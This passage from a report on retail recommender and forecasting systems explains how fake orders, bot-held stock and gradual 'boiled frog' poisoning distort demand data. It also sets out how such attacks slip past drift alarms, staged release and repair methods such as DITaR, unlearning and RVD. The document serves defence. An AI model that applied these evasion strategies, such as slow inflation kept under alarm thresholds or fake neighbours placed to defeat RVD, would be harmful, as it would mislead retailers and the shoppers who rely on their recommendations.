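The usual correction is the *Kaplan–Meier* estimator, which comes from survival analysis. It redistributes the weight of each sold-out day among the days with higher recorded sales. Suppose a shop sold 40, 60, 80 and 100 units on four days and ran out only on the day it sold 60. Each day starts with a weight of one quarter. The estimator splits the sold-out day's quarter equally between the 80-unit and 100-unit days, raising the weight of each to three eighths.

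Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the exact worst-case regret of this method. If past stock was always below some fixed level, the method stopped improving after a few tens of records. Replacing one of 50 censored records with a day that had enough stock to reveal all demand cut the worst-case regret by 23.5 per cent, and replacing five cut it by about 61 per cent. On a product whose demand never exceeds 200 and whose two unit costs add up to £20, five such days would reduce it from about £170 to £70 a period. A new policy they designed did better. With five fully observed days, its regret was only 5.3 per cent above the minimum possible with all 50 days fully observed.

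### Bots make the stock records false too

Bots that hold stock can make these records understate or overstate demand. In the earlier example, bots kept 80 of a shop's 100 games consoles in baskets all day, so it sold only 20. Its records show 80 left at closing time, so demand appears to have been exactly 20. If the bots instead buy the 80 and return them the following week, the shop sells out and demand appears to have been at least 100, even if only 60 real shoppers wanted a console.

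A correction for censoring treats the first record as correct and exaggerates the second. In the four-day example, suppose the shop sold out at 60 only because fake buyers took half the stock, so real demand that day was 30. With β at 0.7, the true demand figures of 30, 40, 80 and 100 give an order of 80. Treating recorded sales as demand also gives 80, but Kaplan–Meier gives 100. Kaplan–Meier is the better method when the data are honest, but it does worse here because it treats the sell-out as evidence of unrecorded demand.

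The algorithm by Hssaine and Sinclair has a similar weakness. It uses only the days with the largest stock level and compares the share of them that ended with stock left against β. If the share is clearly above β, it orders the estimated quantile. If the share is clearly below β, it orders an amount between that stock level and an assumed upper limit, and if the result is unclear, it orders the stock level itself. Suppose β is 90 per cent and the largest stock level is 190 kettles, which leaves some unsold on 95 per cent of honest days. If fake buyers empty the shelf on one day in ten, the share falls to 85.5 per cent, and with enough records the algorithm will estimate that the best order is larger than any stock level the shop has tried.

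Relying on a few high-stock days to estimate demand also creates a risk, because an attacker who can recognise those days needs to falsify very little data. A shop that runs high-stock trials should probably check the data from them with extra care, for instance by waiting for returns and leaving out days with unusual basket activity, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Even genuine sales records can be insufficient to determine the right order. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives an example in which each day's demand is either zero or one. A fifth of the records show demand of zero, a fifth show one, and the other 60 per cent come from days with no stock, when demand is hidden. Demand on the hidden days may differ from demand on the visible ones if stocking decisions depended on forecasts that nobody saved. The paper limits this difference with a number Γ,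 the largest allowed ratio between the odds of zero demand on the two kinds of day. With Γ at 11, the overall probability of zero demand could be anything from 25 to 75 per cent. Placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80, so ordering is right if the probability is 25 per cent and wrong if it is 75 per cent. In either case, the wrong choice costs an extra 0.25 on average. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range. Raising Γ allows for larger differences between hidden and visible days, but not for fake sales in the visible records.

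## How is accuracy kept up as shoppers, seasons and attackers change?

Retailers retrain their models to keep up with changing shopping patterns, but each retraining also takes in any new false records. Slow poisoning is especially hard to detect because it looks the same as genuine growth.

Suppose real demand for a kettle stays at 100 a week, but a seller's fake orders raise the recorded total by 2 per cent every week. This never triggers an alarm set for weekly rises of more than 5 per cent. After 26 weeks, the shop records 167 sales a week. The attack takes about 830 fake orders, which would cost roughly $5,000 at $6 each, as in the earlier example.

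A fixed baseline catches this much sooner. If the shop compares every week with the original 100, the alarm goes off in week 3, when the total reaches 106. However, real growth of 2 per cent a week also sets it off in week 3. If the shop then assumes the growth is fake and keeps ordering 100 kettles, it will miss 40 per cent of demand by week 26.

Sales also vary by chance. If shoppers buy independently, a product that sells 100 a week on average will exceed 105 in nearly three weeks out of ten, even without growth or an attack. The alarm would go off falsely less often on a category that sells 10,000 a week, where chance moves the total by only about 1 per cent, but 67 fake kettle orders would be too few to trigger it. Seasonal goods need a seasonal baseline, such as the same week last year, but an attack that lasts longer than a year raises that baseline too.

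More elaborate drift detectors can still fail. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that commonly used detectors can miss changes that follow certain patterns. An attacker can also poison the data while demand is really changing. Even a small amount of poisoned data can significantly slow a model's adaptation then, according to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). In a heatwave, for example, fake refunds could delay the rise in a shop's forecast for fans.

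Security researchers call gradual poisoning a "boiled frog" attack. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) says the attacker adds slightly more false data in each round to avoid detection. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied such attacks on anomaly detectors that retrain periodically. When the detectors retrained on a random mixture of old and new data, the attacker had to add more false points, but the overall findings stayed the same. Keeping old data may therefore make slow poisoning harder, but the model would also adapt more slowly.

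### Keeping a reference set trustworthy and current

A shop can check each retrained model against a trusted reference set, such as 2,000 orders picked at random from customers who have bought and kept goods for years. The shop gives the model these customers' histories from before those orders and looks at what it recommends.

Average accuracy on the set is not a sensitive test. If the recommendations include the next purchase for 12 per cent of customers, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall to 11 per cent would not stand out. Counting how often each product appears is more sensitive. If an attack raised a kettle's target exposure from 0.2 to 3 per cent, the kettle would appear in 60 of the 2,000 lists instead of about 4.

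The test set has to change with the seasons, because orders from June are a poor guide to Christmas shopping. The shop could replace a sixth of it every month, adding orders only after the waiting period for returns. It should choose them at random, so that a seller can't aim fake orders at the set, and check them without using the current model. If it accepted only orders that the model rated as plausible, a poisoned model would influence which data it was tested on. Keeping the previous year's set as well lets the shop check whether a new model has become less accurate on last Christmas's orders.

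Even so, 2,000 orders can't cover 100,000 products, and a patient attacker's accounts may eventually qualify as trusted customers. For stock forecasts, a retailer with physical shops could use till sales as the reference. If online orders for the kettle rise by 67 per cent while till sales stay flat, the gap is worth investigating, though a real move to online shopping would look the same.

### Releasing a new model gradually

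The shop can run a new model beside the old one for a day before it affects anybody, and compare their prices, orders and recommendation lists. Any large difference needs an explanation. This comparison catches a sudden attack but misses the slow 2 per cent attack, because each week's forecast is close to the last. Comparing the new model with one from six months earlier reveals the slow rise, but it also picks up every genuine change since then.

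*Staged release* limits the damage from faults that the comparison misses. The shop uses the new model for 1 per cent of visitors, then 10 per cent, then everyone. Suppose a faulty model loses £0.50 a visit and the shop has 100,000 visits a day. The shop would lose £3,500 in a week at 1 per cent, compared with £350,000 at full release.

The small group also makes faults harder to detect. If 3 per cent of visitors buy something, the trial group makes about 210 purchases in that week, and purchases would have to fall by roughly 14 per cent to stand out from chance. A promoted kettle may not reduce total sales at all, because it takes purchases from other kettles. An attacker who can tell which visitors get the new model can also manipulate the trial results by adding fake clicks to that group.

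### Going back, and limiting each decision

If a model goes wrong, the shop can return to a stored version, which engineers call a *rollback*. It needs to store the list of training records with each version so that it can tell which version came before the false records. It must also exclude the suspect records from the next retraining, or the fault will return.

Rollback suits sudden attacks better than gradual ones. In the 26-week example, going back one week still leaves recorded demand 64 per cent too high. To get the error below 5 per cent, the shop has to go back 24 weeks, to a model that has no data on the current season or any product launched since.

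Caps on a model's decisions limit losses before anyone knows what is wrong. Suppose a poisoned model would cut a kettle's price from £50 to £25, and the shop sells 100 a day at either price. With no cap, the shop loses £7,500 in revenue over three days. If the price can fall by at most 5 per cent a day, it loses about £1,450. But the price still reaches £25 on the fourteenth day, so the shop also needs a fixed minimum price.

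A cap on stock orders has the same weakness. If orders can rise by at most 20 per cent a week, an attacker who inflates recorded demand by 2 per cent a week never reaches the limit, while a shop facing a heatwave needs four weeks to double its order of fans. An additional cap at 50 per cent above the starting level would stop the slow attack in week 21, but it would also stop orders for a genuinely successful product from rising past that level. Staff can raise the cap when they find a real cause for the growth.

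These routines are based on arithmetic and ordinary engineering practice. None of the retail studies described here measures how much the routines reduce losses from poisoning.

### Correcting a model without starting again

Once the shop suspects particular records, it has to remove their effect. Full retraining takes time, and a hired buyer's history may contain only a few fake orders among many real ones. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders*, present a repair called DITaR for this situation. It works on recommenders that predict the next purchase from the order of earlier ones:

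1. Build two views of each shopping history. In the first, a language model turns product descriptions into numbers. The second mainly reflects which products shoppers tend to buy together or in sequence.
2. Score every order for signs of fakery. The score rises if the two views disagree about the product or about what should come next, if the product's popularity is unusual for the history, or if the order breaks the local pattern of purchases.
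3. Estimate how much harm each suspicious order does.
4. Adjust the model to undo the harmful orders, and leave the others alone.

A birthday present may look odd in step 2, but removing it might make the model worse. The third step therefore uses an *influence function*, which estimates how the model's error on clean records would change if it had never learned from a given order. The harm of order k is

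−g_v · H⁻¹ g_k

Here g_k is the gradient of the training error on that order, meaning the direction in which changing the model's numbers raises the error fastest. g_v is the gradient of the error on a clean validation set, and H describes how quickly the gradients change. Suppose a model has a single number, with g_v = 0.4, H = 2 and g_k = −0.1. The harm is then −(0.4 × −0.1) / 2 = 0.02. The order is harmful because learning from it pushed the number up, and a higher number means more error on the clean records.

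The fourth step reverses ordinary training on the harmful orders by adjusting the model's parameters to raise its error on them. It then makes a much smaller adjustment to lower the error on clean data. DITaR repeats both adjustments while monitoring accuracy.

Qin and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-1M film ratings and on data about Amazon beauty products and Yelp businesses. They replaced genuine records with fake ones that repeated a product, inserted an unrelated one or swapped the order of two purchases. Fakes made up 14 per cent of the film data and 12 per cent of the beauty data. The paper reports 43,165 fakes in the Yelp data and puts their share at 13.18 per cent, but 43,165 is only 1.3 per cent of the records.

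The table shows results for SASRec, a widely used recommender of this kind. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases in which the model ranked the shopper's actual next choice in the top ten against a sample of other products. SISA and RecEraser are older repair methods that split the data into parts.

| Method | Films | Beauty | Yelp | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 43.3 | 33.6 | 51.6 | not given |
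| Fakes removed, fully retrained | 43.1 | 33.2 | 49.3 | 140–175 |
| SISA | 21.9 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 60–119 |
| RecEraser | 38.1 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 43–55 |
| DITaR | 43.9 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 5 |

DITaR matched or beat full retraining here and needed only five passes through the data. With another recommender, GRU4Rec, retraining was slightly better on the beauty data. The paper gives no times in minutes, and the pass count leaves out the work of building the two views and estimating the harm of each order, so DITaR probably saves less time than the table suggests.

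The test setup also favours DITaR over retraining. Because the fakes replaced genuine records, deleting them left retraining with less data than the clean model had. In practice, a fake order usually adds to a history, so deleting it removes no genuine data. The main results omit the poisoned model's accuracy before repair, so they don't show how much accuracy DITaR recovered.

DITaR's definition of harm is a bigger concern for a retailer. In these tests, some fake orders improved accuracy, especially the swapped purchases, and DITaR deliberately leaves such orders in place. Some of them could still promote a product, and the paper doesn't report how much exposure the targeted products got. DITaR also needs clean records to judge harm, so the shop still depends on its trusted reference set.

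### Can a model forget?

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Ideally, the result is the model the shop would have obtained by training without those records.

SISA and RecEraser divide the data into parts and train a separate model on each. To delete a record, the shop retrains only the model whose part contained it. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) points out that this saves little retraining when the deletions are scattered. If 50 fake users are spread at random across ten parts, every part almost certainly contains at least one, so the shop has to retrain all ten models.

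Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. Some use influence functions. According to *Obliviate* (2026), the most complete of these gives results close to retraining but needs slow, repeated calculations and a lot of memory. Other methods shift the model away from the deleted records, then train it briefly on the rest.

*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026) compared seven approximate methods across several kinds of recommender. The researchers added spam equal to 1 per cent of the training data, then removed it in batches of 256 spam users. The next table shows the difference in accuracy between four methods and full retraining on three retail data sets, using the most accurate recommender for each.

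| Method | Dunnhumby (retail baskets) | Ta-Feng (groceries) | RSC15 (online shopping sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | +5.1% | −1.2% | +0.0% |
| Fanchuan | +9.9% | −7.1% | −22.8% |
| Kookmin | +4.9% | −2.1% | −20.5% |
| Seif | +2.7% | −11.6% | −99.9% |

Of the four unlearning methods, SCIF, which uses influence functions and was designed for recommenders, was the steadiest. The other three came from a general unlearning competition, and one of them made the online shopping model nearly useless. Repeated deletions made such failures more likely, especially in recommenders that learn from sequences.

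Speed matters in unlearning because real shops hold so much data. The European retailer Bol has over 13 million users and 2.3 billion recorded interactions, according to *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025). Team leaders at European companies told Lubitzsch and colleagues that deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can itself take a day. The researchers therefore looked for methods about 1,000 times faster than retraining and within 1 per cent of its accuracy, and found that most fell short. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can also use poisoned records to slow unlearning down.

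In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and the promoted product's exposure. Their generative recommender identifies products by codes made of tokens, so making it forget a kettle can also affect a teapot whose code shares some of the same tokens. On Amazon beauty data, a common repair kept 97 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy overall, but only 87 per cent for products whose codes began with the same tokens as the promoted product's. With their method, NAU, accuracy for these products was slightly higher than the retrained model's.

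In the same tests, the share of shoppers shown the promoted beauty product differed by 0.90 percentage points between the poisoned and retrained models. SCIF made this worse, widening the gap to 1.31 points, while NAU narrowed it to 0.08. But the retrained model showed the product to only 0.07 per cent of shoppers, so removing it from every list would have produced almost the same gap as NAU. The test therefore can't distinguish an accurate repair from one that suppresses the product completely. A seller could exploit a repair that suppresses products by placing fake orders for a competitor's kettle and waiting for the shop to unlearn them.

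In a related test, NAU took 3.7 seconds, compared with almost five hours for retraining. The researchers list repeated deletion requests as a limitation of their experiments, and the attack was mild, so these results don't show how well NAU would work against a determined attacker.

### When the shop finds only some of the fakes

Even full retraining fails if enough false records stay in the data, because the new model learns from them again (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 1 per cent of the training data was manipulated, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the defender identified and deleted 80 per cent of the manipulated records. An unlearning method called SSD removed one type of poison with only 10 per cent of the manipulated records identified, but that poison was a planted trigger rather than a campaign to promote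 a product.

Other evidence on unlearning from outside retail is discouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude that current unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found in tests on image classifiers that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack. A shop that can afford to retrain should probably do so, and use unlearning as a stopgap.

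*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2024) describes a method, RVD, that adjusts the model just before each recommendation and doesn't need to identify fake shoppers. The system finds the shoppers whose vectors lie closest to the current shopper's, briefly trains the model on their records, makes the recommendation, and then restores the original model. The idea is that most of a genuine shopper's neighbours are also genuine, so the extra training weakens what the model learned from fakes elsewhere.

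The tests used about 3 per cent fake users, who promoted five unpopular items. On MovieLens-1M with a basic recommender, several attacks put a promoted film in the top 50 for over 90 per cent of users. RVD cut this to below 1 per cent in most cases, but the MixInf attack still reached 56 per cent. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or improved.

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the recommender but did not design an attack against RVD itself. An obvious attack would put fake users close to the intended customers. The film test used 12 neighbours. If four of them were fake toaster buyers who had also bought the kettle, the extra training could strengthen the promotion. The paper's proof doesn't rule this out, and it assumes a simpler error function than most recommenders use.

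The adjustment slows every recommendation. On Yelp data with about 14,600 users, the time per user rose from 0.007 to 0.131 seconds for one neural recommender and from 0.16 to 1.27 seconds for another. At a million visits a day, the first recommender would need about 36 hours of computing instead of two. Storing each shopper's neighbours would save some of that time. The poison also stays in the underlying model and takes full effect again if the shop switches RVD off.

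| Repair | What the shop must know | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Nearly all the harmful fakes | After finding them, for up to a day |
| Machine unlearning | Usually the same | Between retrainings |
| DITaR | A set of clean records | After finding suspicious orders |
| RVD | Nothing about the fakes | Before every recommendation |

### Genuine clicks that keep an attack going

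Suppose 500 fake orders lift a kettle to the top of its category. Over the next month, 60,000 genuine shoppers see it and 600 buy it. A better kettle in fifth place gets 20,000 views and 400 purchases. The shop then deletes the fake orders. If it ranks by sales, the first kettle still leads by 600 genuine sales to 400, so it stays at the top and keeps attracting more buyers. Unlike the early lock-in described for learning from clicks, this happens even after the shop removes every fake order.

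The shop can reduce the problem by accounting for how often it displayed each product. The first kettle sold to 1 per cent of the people who saw it, and the second to 2 per cent. Shoppers may favour whatever comes first, so the comparison should also allow for position. It is more reliable to swap the two kettles for a small random share of visits and see which sells better in the same place, although some shoppers will see a worse list during the test. Orders from these random lists would also improve the trusted reference set, because even a genuine order can result from a poisoned ranking.

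Stock forecasts need correcting at the same time. If the kettle would normally sell 60 a month, a forecast based on its month at the top will be ten times too high once the ranking is corrected. Filtering out fake orders won't fix the forecast, because the orders remaining in those records are real.

The usual test of unlearning does not detect this effect. Researchers compare the repaired model with one retrained on the same data minus the fakes, and that data still contains every genuine click, including those the poisoned lists prompted. A repaired model could match the retrained one perfectly and still rank the kettle at the top. To measure how long the kettle's extra exposure lasts, a simulation would have to let shoppers respond to the poisoned lists, delete the fakes a few months later, and keep retraining the model.

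### Defences followed from month to month

No recommender defence described here comes with a test of repeated retraining on new data as shoppers' tastes change. The ranking and pricing methods that learn continuously are tested on simulated shoppers over many rounds, but the shoppers' tastes are usually fixed. *ERASE* repeats its deletions without adding new genuine data. The closest study tests a defence through repeated retraining, but it concerns news headlines.

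*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a defence based on when records arrive instead of how many are false. Attackers can create any number of records but can't backdate them if the company sets the timestamps. The defence trains a separate model on each month's data and takes a majority vote of the latest 24. An attack that began 11 months ago can affect at most 11 of those models. If the other 13 agree, the attackers can't change the result, however many false records they added.

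The test used almost 192,000 news headlines from 2012 to 2017. The method predicted each headline's category and updated its vote every month for 35 months. For a sizeable share of headlines, the proof guaranteed that no attack started within the previous 8 to 11 months could have changed the prediction. The method reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The guarantees are calculated, so the test didn't require actual attacks.

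The best length of training history also varied by topic in the headline data. A model trained on the latest month classified 59 per cent of world news headlines correctly, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the latest year. For travel headlines, the model trained on the year did better, at 62 per cent compared with 52. A shop might similarly want to use a short history for fashion and a long one for kettles.

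The vote doesn't distinguish a patient attacker from a lasting change in taste. If shoppers permanently switched from steel kettles to glass ones, it might take 13 months for 24 monthly models to produce a majority for glass, and an attacker who kept going that long could win the same majority. Using six models would let the shop follow the real change after four months, but an attacker could then succeed in four months too.
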